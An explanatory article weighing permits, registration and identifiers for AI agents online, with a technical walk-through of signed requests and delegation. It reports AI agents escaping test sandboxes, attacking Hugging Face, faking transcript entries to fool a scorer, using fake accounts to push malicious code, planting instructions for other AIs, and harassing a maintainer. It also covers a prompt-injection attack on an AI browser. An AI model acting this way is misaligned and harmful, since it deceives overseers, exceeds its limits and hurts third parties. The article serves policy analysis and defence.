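# Should autonomous AI agents need permits to operate on the open internet?

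## What would it mean for an AI agent to need a permit?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal and carries out a series of actions towards it without a person approving each step. Agents now browse websites, buy things, send email and run code, mostly on computers and networks that don't belong to the people who started them. A permit would be permission that somebody must get before an agent may operate, and that an authority could refuse, limit or withdraw. The internet has no general permit requirement for software. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain said in a podcast interview that, by default, people may do anything on the internet that no rule explicitly prohibits (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, 2024).

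Experts do not agree on where ordinary software stops and agents begin. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University, lists properties that make a system more of an agent rather than drawing a line. These are complex goals, complicated surroundings, the ability to make and revise its own plans, and direct action instead of advice. All of them come in degrees, which makes it hard to write a law that specifies who needs a permit. Basic facts about the field are also missing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents because it was unclear who was developing the most influential ones or in which domains people were deploying them.

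### One booking, four parties

Suppose a woman in Leeds tells an agent to get her to Lisbon on Friday for less than £200. The agent opens several airlines' sites and compares fares. It logs in to her frequent-flyer account, pays with her card, and emails the hotel that she will arrive late. The language model inside the agent produces only text. Ordinary software around the model, which programmers call scaffolding, feeds it a description of the page, turns its reply into a click or a keystroke, and repeats the process with the next page.

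The developer is whoever built the model or the agent product, and these may be two different companies. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its deployment. The user is the person on whose behalf it acts. If the woman runs the agent on her own laptop, she is both operator and user. If a travel company runs it for her, the company is the operator and she is the user. A permit rule would have to specify which one of these parties must apply. The choice matters because a developer with millions of customers may not know what each of them is using the agent to do.

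### What reaches the airline

The airline receives a series of web requests, each of which fetches a page or submits a form. A request arrives with some clues to its origin. One is the IP address, the number of the network connection it came from, which may belong to a household, an office or a data centre. Another is the user-agent string, a short line of text in which the program names itself, for instance as a certain version of the Chrome browser. (The phrase is old web jargon for any program that fetches pages, and has nothing to do with AI.)

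The program supplies that line itself, and nothing in the protocol checks it. The web's basic standard, the RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, recommends sending the line but does not require it. It discourages programs from using one another's names, but if one does, it lets the recipient assume that the user wants the pages meant for the other program. An agent can also pass for a person without falsifying anything. If it operates an ordinary copy of Chrome on the woman's laptop, the airline receives Chrome's usual line, which is accurate, from her usual internet address.

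The same standard includes an early way to identify who controls a robot, a field called From that holds that person's email address. Robots are supposed to fill it in so that a site's staff can contact someone when things go wrong. Browsers rarely send it when people are browsing, and the standard warns that sending it without the user's consent may conflict with their privacy. It also tells sites not to use the field to decide whom to let in, because anyone who observes the request can read the address. The field gives sites no way to verify who controls the robot.

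Logging in makes it even harder to tell who acted. The agent enters the woman's password, and the airline's records show that she logged in. If it then buys two tickets by mistake, the log holds no evidence of whether she or the software did it, because a password shows only that whoever entered it had it. The OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for online login, sent the US standards agency a *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that called this sharing of credentials the most pressing security threat from agents. It described private equity firms whose AI assistants work on mergers under a partner's credentials, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The submission does not count such cases, and its contributors build identity systems for a living, but the problem arises whenever an agent logs in as a person.

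Companies that expect software visitors often provide an API, where each program gets its own credentials and limits. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that works through the screen, as a person would, bypasses those controls entirely. The OpenID Foundation's main recommendation is that agents log in with their own credentials, tied both to the software and to the person or organisation behind it. That would allow proper delegation, in which a user grants an agent limited authority that others can check and the user can revoke, such as permission to buy one ticket for under £200 this week. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* lists what a site's operator would now want to know, including which agent is acting, for whom, who authorised it and for how long. Signed requests, which carry a cryptographic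 signature showing which key holder sent them, can provide some of this information.

### From disclosure to permit

People use "ID" and "licence" loosely for requirements that differ a good deal in who must act and what happens if they don't. From least to most strict, these requirements are disclosure, an identifier, registration, certification and a permit.

A disclosure rule would require the operator to have the agent declare on every visit that it is a machine. The airline would not learn whose machine it was. An operator who let the agent pose as a human could face a penalty if anyone noticed. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act of July 2026, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would go somewhat further by making AI-powered web crawlers also disclose their purpose and identity, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026).

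An agent identifier is a label or credential that shows which agent is acting and can link it to someone responsible. The developer or operator would attach it before the agent starts, and the agent would present it to each site or person it deals with. An airline might block an agent without one from its booking page. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, would attach identifiers to single instances, such as one chat session, so that an investigator can tell which running copy did what. They think the case for IDs is strongest where a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people, and the Lisbon agent does both. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing login tokens cannot link what one agent does at an airline with what it does at a hotel, or connect a sub-agent (a helper the agent starts for part of the task) with the agent that created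 it.

Registration means entering an agent, or the company that provides it, in a record without anyone first judging whether it is safe. The developer or operator normally files a name and a contact once, before the agent starts work, and updates the entry when something changes. Someone who fails to register might pay a fine, or lose business if others are allowed to deal only with registered agents. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's proposal as a federal registry of "trusted" agents. This blurs the line between registration and approval, because someone has to decide which agents count as trusted.

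To get certification, a developer submits its agent, or its own procedures, to an approved body, which decides whether they meet a written standard. Only then can the developer display the certificate. Where certification is voluntary, an agent without it may still operate, but cautious airlines and banks may turn it away.

Under a permit rule, an AI agent may not operate until its operator or developer has applied to an authority and received permission. The authority can approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a spending limit or a ban on opening accounts. Running the agent without permission is an offence even if it books a customer the right seat at the right price and nobody loses money. Several jurisdictions regulate the testing of self-driving cars in roughly this way. A state permit would not by itself oblige an airline to serve the agent. A site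 could still publish an opt-out, a machine-readable statement that it does not want some or all automated visits or uses.

The practical effect of a registration rule depends on who has to check the register. A register that no one consults changes very little, but if every airline had to check it before selling a ticket, unregistered agents couldn't buy tickets. The register would then exclude agents much as a permit requirement does, except that any operator willing to give a name could register.

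### Before the act or after the harm

All these duties apply before or while an agent acts, whereas liability applies afterwards, when someone has lost money and wants it back. Toner and colleagues describe the main grounds for liability in American law. For negligence, the injured party has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful they were, but courts mostly reserve this for abnormally dangerous activities such as using explosives. Product liability covers sellers of defective goods, though courts have generally not applied it to software companies. Under the law of agency, an employer, for example, may be liable for what an employee does on its behalf.

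Permits burden every operator before any harm occurs, including the great majority whose agents would never have hurt anyone. Liability places little burden on careful operators, but victims must first suffer the harm and then find a defendant. Finding a defendant requires attribution, which means tracing an action back to the operator or user responsible. An identifier doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it may determine whether a victim can sue, so it is useful even to people who would rather leave everything to the courts.

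### The calls of 2024

People began calling for such rules when agents still barely worked. At their workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a library book in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. That summer Zittrain published "We Need to Control AI Agents Now" in *The Atlantic*. He explained in the October interview that the matter was urgent because nobody keeps an inventory of where AI models are in use. He compared them to asbestos, which is useful, gets installed everywhere, and is very hard to find once people learn what is wrong with it. He also worried about agents that keep running after everyone has stopped paying attention to them. Somebody could pay for ten years of computing in advance and walk away, or spend $500 on having an agent make a named person miserable wherever they appear online.

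Zittrain proposed three measures that stop short of a permit. Agents should owe their users something like the loyalty that a financial adviser owes a client, so that the flight agent does not choose the airline that pays its maker a commission. They should have a limit on the number of steps they can take before a human has to revive them, modelled on the "time to live" counter that stops lost packets of data from circling the internet for ever. Their traffic should also carry a label that identifies it as an agent's and offers a way to reach the person behind it. He compared the label to a number plate, which lets a driver report a car that cut them off without knowing who was driving. To encourage people to use labels, he suggested capping their liability if they did, and he expected businesses to treat unlabelled agents with suspicion.

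*How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024), an essay published in *Fortune* on 17 October 2024, calls for mandatory registration and identification of agents that take part in online transactions. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to verify both. Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, compares agents with other newcomers to the economy. Workers show identification, and a new company registers a name, an address and a person whom others can sue, but an agent could start doing business without any of this. Hadfield argues that a named person or business should answer for each agent. In time, the law might also make agents themselves liable, as it does with corporations, with assets of their own to pay damages.

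Hadfield also explains why suing afterwards would not be enough. The victim may never find the person who launched the agent, and tracing them may cost more than the claim is worth. Even if the victim sues the right person, the law mostly holds people responsible for what they should have foreseen, and these systems' behaviour is hard to foresee. Hadfield concedes that a register would have to define what counts as one agent, since software can exist in many copies at once, but she thinks lawmakers could do this, much as they have for companies.

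Hadfield has since softened her position. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop held that August, describe a privately run register that gives each agent a pseudonymous number. Depending on how much was at stake, the airline could ignore the number, confirm that it exists, or ask the register for more. After a harm, a court could order disclosure of the owner's name. The scheme would need no new law or agency. They still want stricter requirements for consequential steps such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. Zittrain's side has not settled the matter either. *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's notice of a workshop he helped organise in February, still lists as an open question whether identification standards can come from industry, regulation or some new collaboration.

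### The case for permits and the case against

Supporters of permits can draw most of their arguments from people who proposed weaker measures. An agent can do damage in minutes, while a lawsuit takes years and the defendant may be abroad, unable to pay or impossible to identify. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that enforcers will need some way to identify malicious users who do harm through agents. A permit system would establish operators' identities in advance, set conditions where the risk is high, and let the authority revoke the permit of an operator who breaks them. Zittrain observed that technologies seem to pass straight from a stage when it is too early to judge them to one when it is too late to act. He preferred to act early, because adding labels to agents already in use would be much harder.

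Opponents reply that a permit binds only the people who apply for one. A fraudster's agent would keep using a stolen password and an ordinary browser, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that thieves could steal agent IDs too. It adds that businesses serving both humans and agents may find it hard to require IDs. A site that tried would have to test every visitor, and Hadfield and colleagues accept that identity systems can burden people who must prove they are not machines, and can expose what agents and their owners have been doing. An article in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, warns that central registries would make agents dependent on a few gatekeepers and entrench closed platforms. Opponents can also cite Zittrain, whose book on the future of the internet celebrated people's freedom to put something new online without anyone's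 accreditation. He grants that this freedom has caused many of the internet's problems, but recalls that most people thought it a good trade-off for a free society.

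## What harm have agents done online, and would a permit have prevented it?

A permit rule faces difficulties both with fraudsters who never apply and with well-known organisations that would qualify. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran the agents in the two best-documented incidents of 2026. Either organisation would probably have got a permit without trouble.

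### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Most of the trouble came from an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have kept it away from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from attempting cyberattacks, to see what the models could do without them.

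Some of the exercises had no solution. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. They did this for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them, but it chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. On 8 July an agent with an impossible exercise began leaving messages in an internal store of software packages that other agents could reach. More than 50 joined in within a few hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Some handed out assignments. Others recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to risk their own runs to get information the rest could use.

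To get passing scores, the agents soon worked out how to generate the right answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never built such a check, but the agents searched for clues to how the scorer worked so that they could get around it. Some looked on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, and about 700 agents joined the attack on it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because it might help the group's research into cheating.

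Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They got in partly by using Hugging Face users' login credentials that were exposed on the internet.

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It did not know which model was involved and named no suspect. It had reported the attack to law enforcement and had found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

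The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its own data. It made the connection only on 20 July, when it was following up a separate alert about its internal systems and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

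An agent identifier would probably have made little difference. The agents were using other people's logins and relaying some of their traffic through other companies' services, so an ID that each agent had to present itself would never have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could have had its network label all outgoing traffic, but the agents had found a way around its network controls. At best, Hugging Face would have learned from a label whom to call several days before it otherwise did. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July without knowing whose they were. A register would have added almost nothing, since OpenAI was easy to find once anyone suspected it.

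OpenAI also would not have applied for a permit to operate these agents on the internet, because it meant to keep them off it. A permit for dangerous tests, with conditions about when to stop, might have done more. In May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents probing the company's research systems, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the package store. OpenAI took the store offline, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the new message board appeared a day later.

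A rule that required operators to end a test once agents had attacked their own systems would have stopped the June run. Whether it would have prevented the July attack depends on what an authority required before testing could resume. OpenAI had the relevant alerts, but it says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand in early July what the communication between agents meant. An inspector who saw only a summary might not have understood it either.

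The case also shows a problem with using an agent's own records to establish who did what. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with false entries, because some agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The examples they saw were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But an investigator would need a second record that the agent could not alter.

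### The British test that reached a real software project

A few weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute also had an incident while testing agents. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The Institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Unlike OpenAI, it deliberately gave the agents internet access, so that they could download tools. It also had the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off, which was common practice in such tests. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

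In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and used accounts for several invented contributors to press one of them to accept the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public notes inviting others on the same exercise to cooperate, and later agents found the notes and reused the accounts it had set up. The Institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

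This went on from 25 to 28 July. The Institute noticed when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. It shut down every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

Part of the explanation is that faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. However, agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly.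 A permit authority therefore could not rely on a model's correct answers about what it is allowed to do.

A permit rule for the open internet would have covered this test, since the Institute intended its agents to go online. But the applicant would have been the government's own testing body, with an obvious public purpose, and an authority would almost certainly have approved it. Any benefit would have come from the permit's conditions. UK AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as newer ones improved. An outside reviewer might have raised the question in time, but might also have deferred to the Institute, which knows more about these tests than almost anyone.

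The Institute has since done much of what a sensible permit would have required. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs the tests. It was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. An incident, rather than a permit rule, prompted these changes.

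An identifier might have shown the project's maintainers that one operator was behind several apparently independent contributors. But the agent posed as humans and disguised its connection, so to catch it, the site hosting the project would have had to check every new account, including those of real people.

### The agent that went after a maintainer

The third case did much less technical damage, but this time the victim could not find out who was responsible. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, because the project wanted a human who understood each contribution. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused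 him of prejudice and of guarding his territory.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. It did not hide that it was an AI, so a disclosure rule would have changed nothing. Shambaugh had nobody to complain to, and no company could switch the agent off. The operator later contacted him anonymously, described the project as a social experiment, and admitted to supervising the agent very little.

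An identifier that led to the operator would have given Shambaugh someone to ask to remove the post, and perhaps to sue. It might also have encouraged the operator to check what the agent was publishing. A register could have done the same if the site hosting the code or the blog had turned away unregistered agents. A permit requirement would have depended on a hobbyist applying for permission to run free software at home. The hobbyist could easily have ignored it if the authority had no way of discovering the agent.

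### Wrong purchases, unwanted email and hijacked agents

Most failures are more mundane. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen without asking him, for about $31 including delivery and fees. OpenAI had intended the agent to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but the safeguard failed. Fowler knew whose product it was, so he would have learned nothing new from an identifier. Certification might have helped if its tests had caught an error that OpenAI's own tests missed.

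Agents have also sent unwanted email. On Christmas Day 2025, the programmer Rob Pike was furious to receive an unsolicited thank-you message from an agent in AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI models pursue open-ended goals together. Again, the operator was known and could fix the problem by telling its agents to stop emailing strangers. Requiring a permit would have been a burdensome way to get the operator to give that instruction, though a standard permit condition against unsolicited email might have prompted it to do so earlier.

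Hijacking is harder to deal with. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, so it may follow commands in the page as if they came from its user. Someone can exploit this by hiding commands in a page, a technique called prompt injection. The woman in Leeds might send her agent to a hotel's page where a guest review contains a command in invisible text to forward her emails. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated such an attack on Comet, an AI browser made by its competitor Perplexity. They asked Comet to summarise a web page, and commands hidden in a comment there led it to reveal the user's email address and a login code. The researchers used a test account, and nobody lost anything.

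Agents can also try to hijack each other. According to UK AISI, an agent in the British test planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them.

If somebody hijacks the Lisbon agent and it sends fraudulent messages, its identifier will lead investigators to the woman in Leeds or to the travel company running the agent for her. Both are victims. To find the culprit, investigators would need to know which page the agent had been reading and who wrote the hidden text, and a register of agents would not contain that information. Testing before release is more useful, because a developer can measure how often an agent follows planted commands and improve it.

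However, testing whether an agent resists hijacking does not show what it might do to strangers on its own initiative. Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5 reports that the model had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for resisting prompt injection, run by the security company Gray Swan. It would have deserved a certificate for resisting hijackers, but the same model accounted for most of the misconduct in the British test.

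### How many agents are out there?

These cases would be easier to weigh if anyone knew how many agents visit websites without incident. The best-known traffic figures don't measure this. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, estimated in its 2025 *Bad Bot Report* that automated programs produced 51% of web traffic in 2024. Customers have more reason to buy that protection if they think bots are widespread. The figure also combines many kinds of program. Crawlers, for example, collect pages in bulk for search engines or for training AI models, while an agent might visit an airline's website to book one ticket.

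Separating the two is difficult even for a company with no product to sell. Crawlers from large firms usually identify themselves by name, so a site can count them. An agent that uses its owner's browser is likely to be counted as a human visitor. Counts of agents that identify themselves are therefore minimums, and some of the growth in these counts may come from a larger share of agents identifying themselves.

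The incidents don't show how often agents cause harm either. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the runs in the British test, but they were attempting a difficult hacking exercise with their filters off, so the figure doesn't apply to shopping agents.

### What was missing

Containment was missing most plainly in OpenAI's case, but also in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed. In all four, Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in the partner's setup, the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant records, and the fourth incident,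 from January, was not discovered until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A permit holder cannot report an incident it does not know about, and Anthropic took months to learn of the fourth.

The UK AI Security Institute did not supervise its agents adequately, and the agent in the Shambaugh case had even less supervision. Poor supervision also contributed to the incident at OpenAI, where staff received an alert but let the run continue. Permit conditions could address these failures, for instance by requiring live monitoring and a named person with authority to stop the agents. The Institute does not think good supervision should be the only safeguard, and argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

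The strongest case for permits seems to be that an authority could demand test results before anyone released an agent. Testers can find this sort of behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes UK AISI's tests of an OpenAI model before its public release. Another AI system simulated the outside world, so nothing could reach real people. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. An authority with the power to refuse a permit could have made OpenAI answer for that result before release. But the testers had again turned off the cybersecurity filters, so the authority would still have had to judge how much the result meant for the product that customers use. Prior testing also does little to prevent harm at the earliest stage of a model's life, since the incidents at OpenAI and the Institute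 happened during the tests that a permit system would rely on.

In the remaining cases, nobody knew who was responsible. Shambaugh's is the clearest, and Hugging Face was in the same position for about a week. Identification looks like a smaller part of the problem than containment or supervision, but this evidence is lopsided. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute could reconstruct what their agents did because they had kept transcripts, and they chose to publish their findings. A fraudster does neither, and victims of anonymous agents may not even realise that software was involved. The cases where an identifier would matter most are therefore the least likely to be recorded.

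## How can an agent prove what it is and whom it acts for?

Identifying an agent can mean establishing which software it is, which running copy of that software acted, or who is responsible for it. In 2026, Scott Shambaugh knew that the agent attacking him ran on OpenClaw, but he wanted to find the person behind it. In another incident that year, the UK AI Security Institute knew it was the operator but had to work out which of its 122 runs had done what. An airline deciding whether to show its fares to an agent may only need to recognise the agent as a product that has behaved well before.

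Engineers have blurred these questions too. Flanagan (2026), who writes about digital identity standards, describes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* a November standards meeting where participants discussed how vague login systems have been about whether an identifier refers to a program or to one running instance of it. Flanagan adds that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A site can also sometimes confirm that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted that authority. If a law only required agents to "identify themselves", an operator could comply by naming the product.

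### A signed request, step by step

The most developed method for showing where an agent's web request came from is Web Bot Auth. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025, and Sandor Major of Google later joined him. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on it that October. The IETF's *WG Action* notice describes bots that would authenticate as belonging to a company or developer, or as part of a product. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current version of the proposal, applies HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a more general 2024 standard for signing web requests.

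Suppose a travel company runs the Lisbon agent on its own servers. The company generates a key pair, which is two long, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. The company's software can use the private key to compute a signature for any piece of text, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature from the public key alone, and the check fails if even one character of the text changes.

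The company then publishes its public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its website. The directory can list several keys, each with the dates it is valid. Sites download the file over an encrypted connection, which confirms that it came from the company's domain. The company doesn't have to contact the airline in advance. Meunier and Major required this because an agent that visits every sort of website could not agree on a separate password with each one.

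To request Friday's flights, the agent's software writes a short text listing the parts of the request that the signature will cover, signs the text, and attaches the signature to the request. Besides the usual page address, a minimal signed request contains the following.

| Part | In this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The airline's domain | Stops anyone reusing the signature at another site |
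| Directory address | The travel company's domain | Shows where to find the public key |
| Key fingerprint | A short code calculated from the public key | Picks out the right key if the directory lists several |
| Created | Tuesday, 10:00:00 | Records when the agent signed |
| Expires | Tuesday, 10:01:00 | Limits how long the signature works |
| Tag | "web-bot-auth" | Separates this from signatures for other purposes |
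| Signature | About 90 characters | Allows the airline to check everything above |

The airline's server reads the directory address, downloads the directory if it has no recent copy, and finds the key that matches the fingerprint. It then reconstructs the signed text from the request and uses the key to check the signature. Cloudflare can do these checks for a site. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the airline can record the visit under the travel company's directory address and admit the agent, slow it down or block it. If the directory is unavailable, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified rather than forged, because otherwise an outage at the travel company would make all its agents look like impostors.

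The airline also has to confirm that the key comes from the directory the request names. If it only checked signatures against a list of every public key it had seen, a dishonest operator could visit once under its own name, then sign a second request with the same key while naming the travel company's directory. The signature would pass, and the airline would blame the travel company. The company could not detect this, because nobody would have consulted its directory.

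Another gap in the minimal version is that it ties the signature to the airline but not to a particular page. Anyone who obtained the signed fare search could reuse its signature on a different request to that airline until the signature expired. Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, but companies that relay traffic for a site may see them. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because Cloudflare does not check whether a signature has been used before.

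The agent can also sign the page address and the type of request, but the signature does not cover the contents of a form unless the agent adds a digest, a short code calculated from those contents. This seldom matters because most automated traffic only reads pages, but a booking form may contain the passenger's name, the date and the number of tickets. If a court is to treat the signature as evidence of what the agent ordered, the travel company will have to sign more than the draft requires.

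### What the airline still doesn't know

A valid signature shows that somebody with a key from the travel company's directory signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major warn that a signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator whose agents get a bad reputation can abandon its directory address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the system for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

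Signing therefore has little to do with safety. If the UK AI Security Institute had signed its agents' traffic, the signature on the request that submitted malicious code would have been as valid as one on a harmless request. If someone hijacks the travel company's agent, the company's software will keep signing whatever the agent sends, so the hijacker doesn't need the private key.

A thief who obtains the private key can run a different agent under the travel company's name. The draft has no way to cancel a key immediately. The company can remove it from the directory, but other sites will accept it until they refresh their copies. That could take another day, because the draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours. If an authority withdrew permits the same way, sites could go on accepting the agent's signatures for hours unless they also checked with the authority.

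Most web requests have no signature, including those from people using ordinary browsers, and Meunier and Major say that a site learns nothing about a visitor from a missing one. Signing therefore does not help sites find undeclared agents.

A valid signature may identify the service running an agent rather than the business using it. Businesses can run their agents on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service. Rijo reports that the service signs browser traffic with its own key, though Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Until then, an airline can tell that an agent runs on Amazon's service but must ask Amazon whose it is.

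Signing suits agents in a company's data centre much better than it suits free software like OpenClaw that people run on their own computers. If the woman in Leeds runs the agent on her laptop and the developer has put its own private key in the program, anyone who installs it may be able to copy the key. If she has her own key, every site she visits can recognise her by it. Meunier and Major advise using keys that represent a company, a role or a piece of software, because a key tied to a particular person exposes that person to tracking. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) would address tracking by letting sites limit a bot's requests without being able to link its visits, but sites also could not block that particular bot.

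### Giving an agent limited authority

Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation. The airline may know whose software is asking for a ticket, but it can't tell whether the woman wanted one. The usual tool for delegation is OAuth, a nearly 20-year-old family of standards that lets people give a program access to an account without handing over their password. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, gives the everyday example of letting an application see a calendar.

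To use it here, the agent sends the woman to the airline's own login page. She logs in and sees what the agent is asking permission to do. If she agrees, the airline issues a token, a piece of data that the agent attaches to later requests instead of her password. The token can expire, and the airline can let her cancel it from her account. The airline can also record which actions were the agent's and which were hers.

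An ordinary token of this kind covers one account with one company, but the trip involves several airlines and a hotel. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending OAuth with three linked credentials. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and the third, a delegation token, connects the two and sets out what the agent may do. South and colleagues also suggest that users could state limits in ordinary language, which software would turn into formal rules that people can inspect. "Get me to Lisbon on Friday for less than £200" might become a date, a destination, a maximum price and an expiry time for the agent's authority.

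A maximum price works well because a seller can check it. A $10 limit would have prevented OpenAI's Operator from spending $31 on eggs, provided that the shop or the card company enforced it. A limit of one ticket is harder to enforce, because two airlines could each receive the same delegation, see that it allows one purchase, and sell the agent a ticket. Somebody, perhaps the card company or whoever issued the delegation, would have to count purchases across both airlines, and would then learn where the agent shops. No such rule can guarantee good judgement, since a £199 flight with a nine-hour stop in Frankfurt would still be within the agent's authority.

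Revocation involves a similar tradeoff. If the woman changes her mind on Wednesday, an airline that inspects only the token will still accept it. The airline could check with the issuer every time, but that again shows the issuer where the agent is. Or the issuer could make each token last a few minutes and keep renewing it until she objects, but the agent could still buy something before the last token expires.

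A detailed delegation may also reveal a lot about the person who gave it. Flanagan contrasts visiting several airlines' websites with telling an agent to find an affordable flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. Nobody involved in the booking necessarily needs all those facts. She worries that as companies exchange more information to establish that an agent is trustworthy, someone may be able to combine them.

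### When the agent starts sub-agents

The Lisbon agent might start a sub-agent to find a hotel, and the sub-agent might use a browser that another company runs. If the first agent passes on its own token, the hotel sub-agent can buy flights with it. It would be safer to give each sub-agent less authority than the agent that started it has, for instance permission to spend £90 on one room. But the hotel would then have to verify every step of the delegation back to the woman, and if she withdrew her permission, the withdrawal would have to reach every sub-agent.

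Meunier and Major give the example of a user, Alice, whose agent fetches a page through a remote browser. The agent signs its part of the request, and the browser adds a signature that covers both the request and the agent's signature. The site can verify both signatures and conclude that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature. It can't conclude that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it, because neither signature includes a grant of authority.

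After harm occurs, an investigator would want to reconstruct the whole chain. Kühlewind (2026) proposed in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that the IETF discuss how to do this when agents work across several companies' services. Under a related IETF draft, different systems would create audit records and pass along enough context to link them. An investigator could then compare what the woman intended, what she authorised and what the agents did. Such records could also expose false entries in an agent's transcripts, like those in the OpenAI case, but they would leave a trail of her travel plans at every company involved.

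### Identifiers for single running copies

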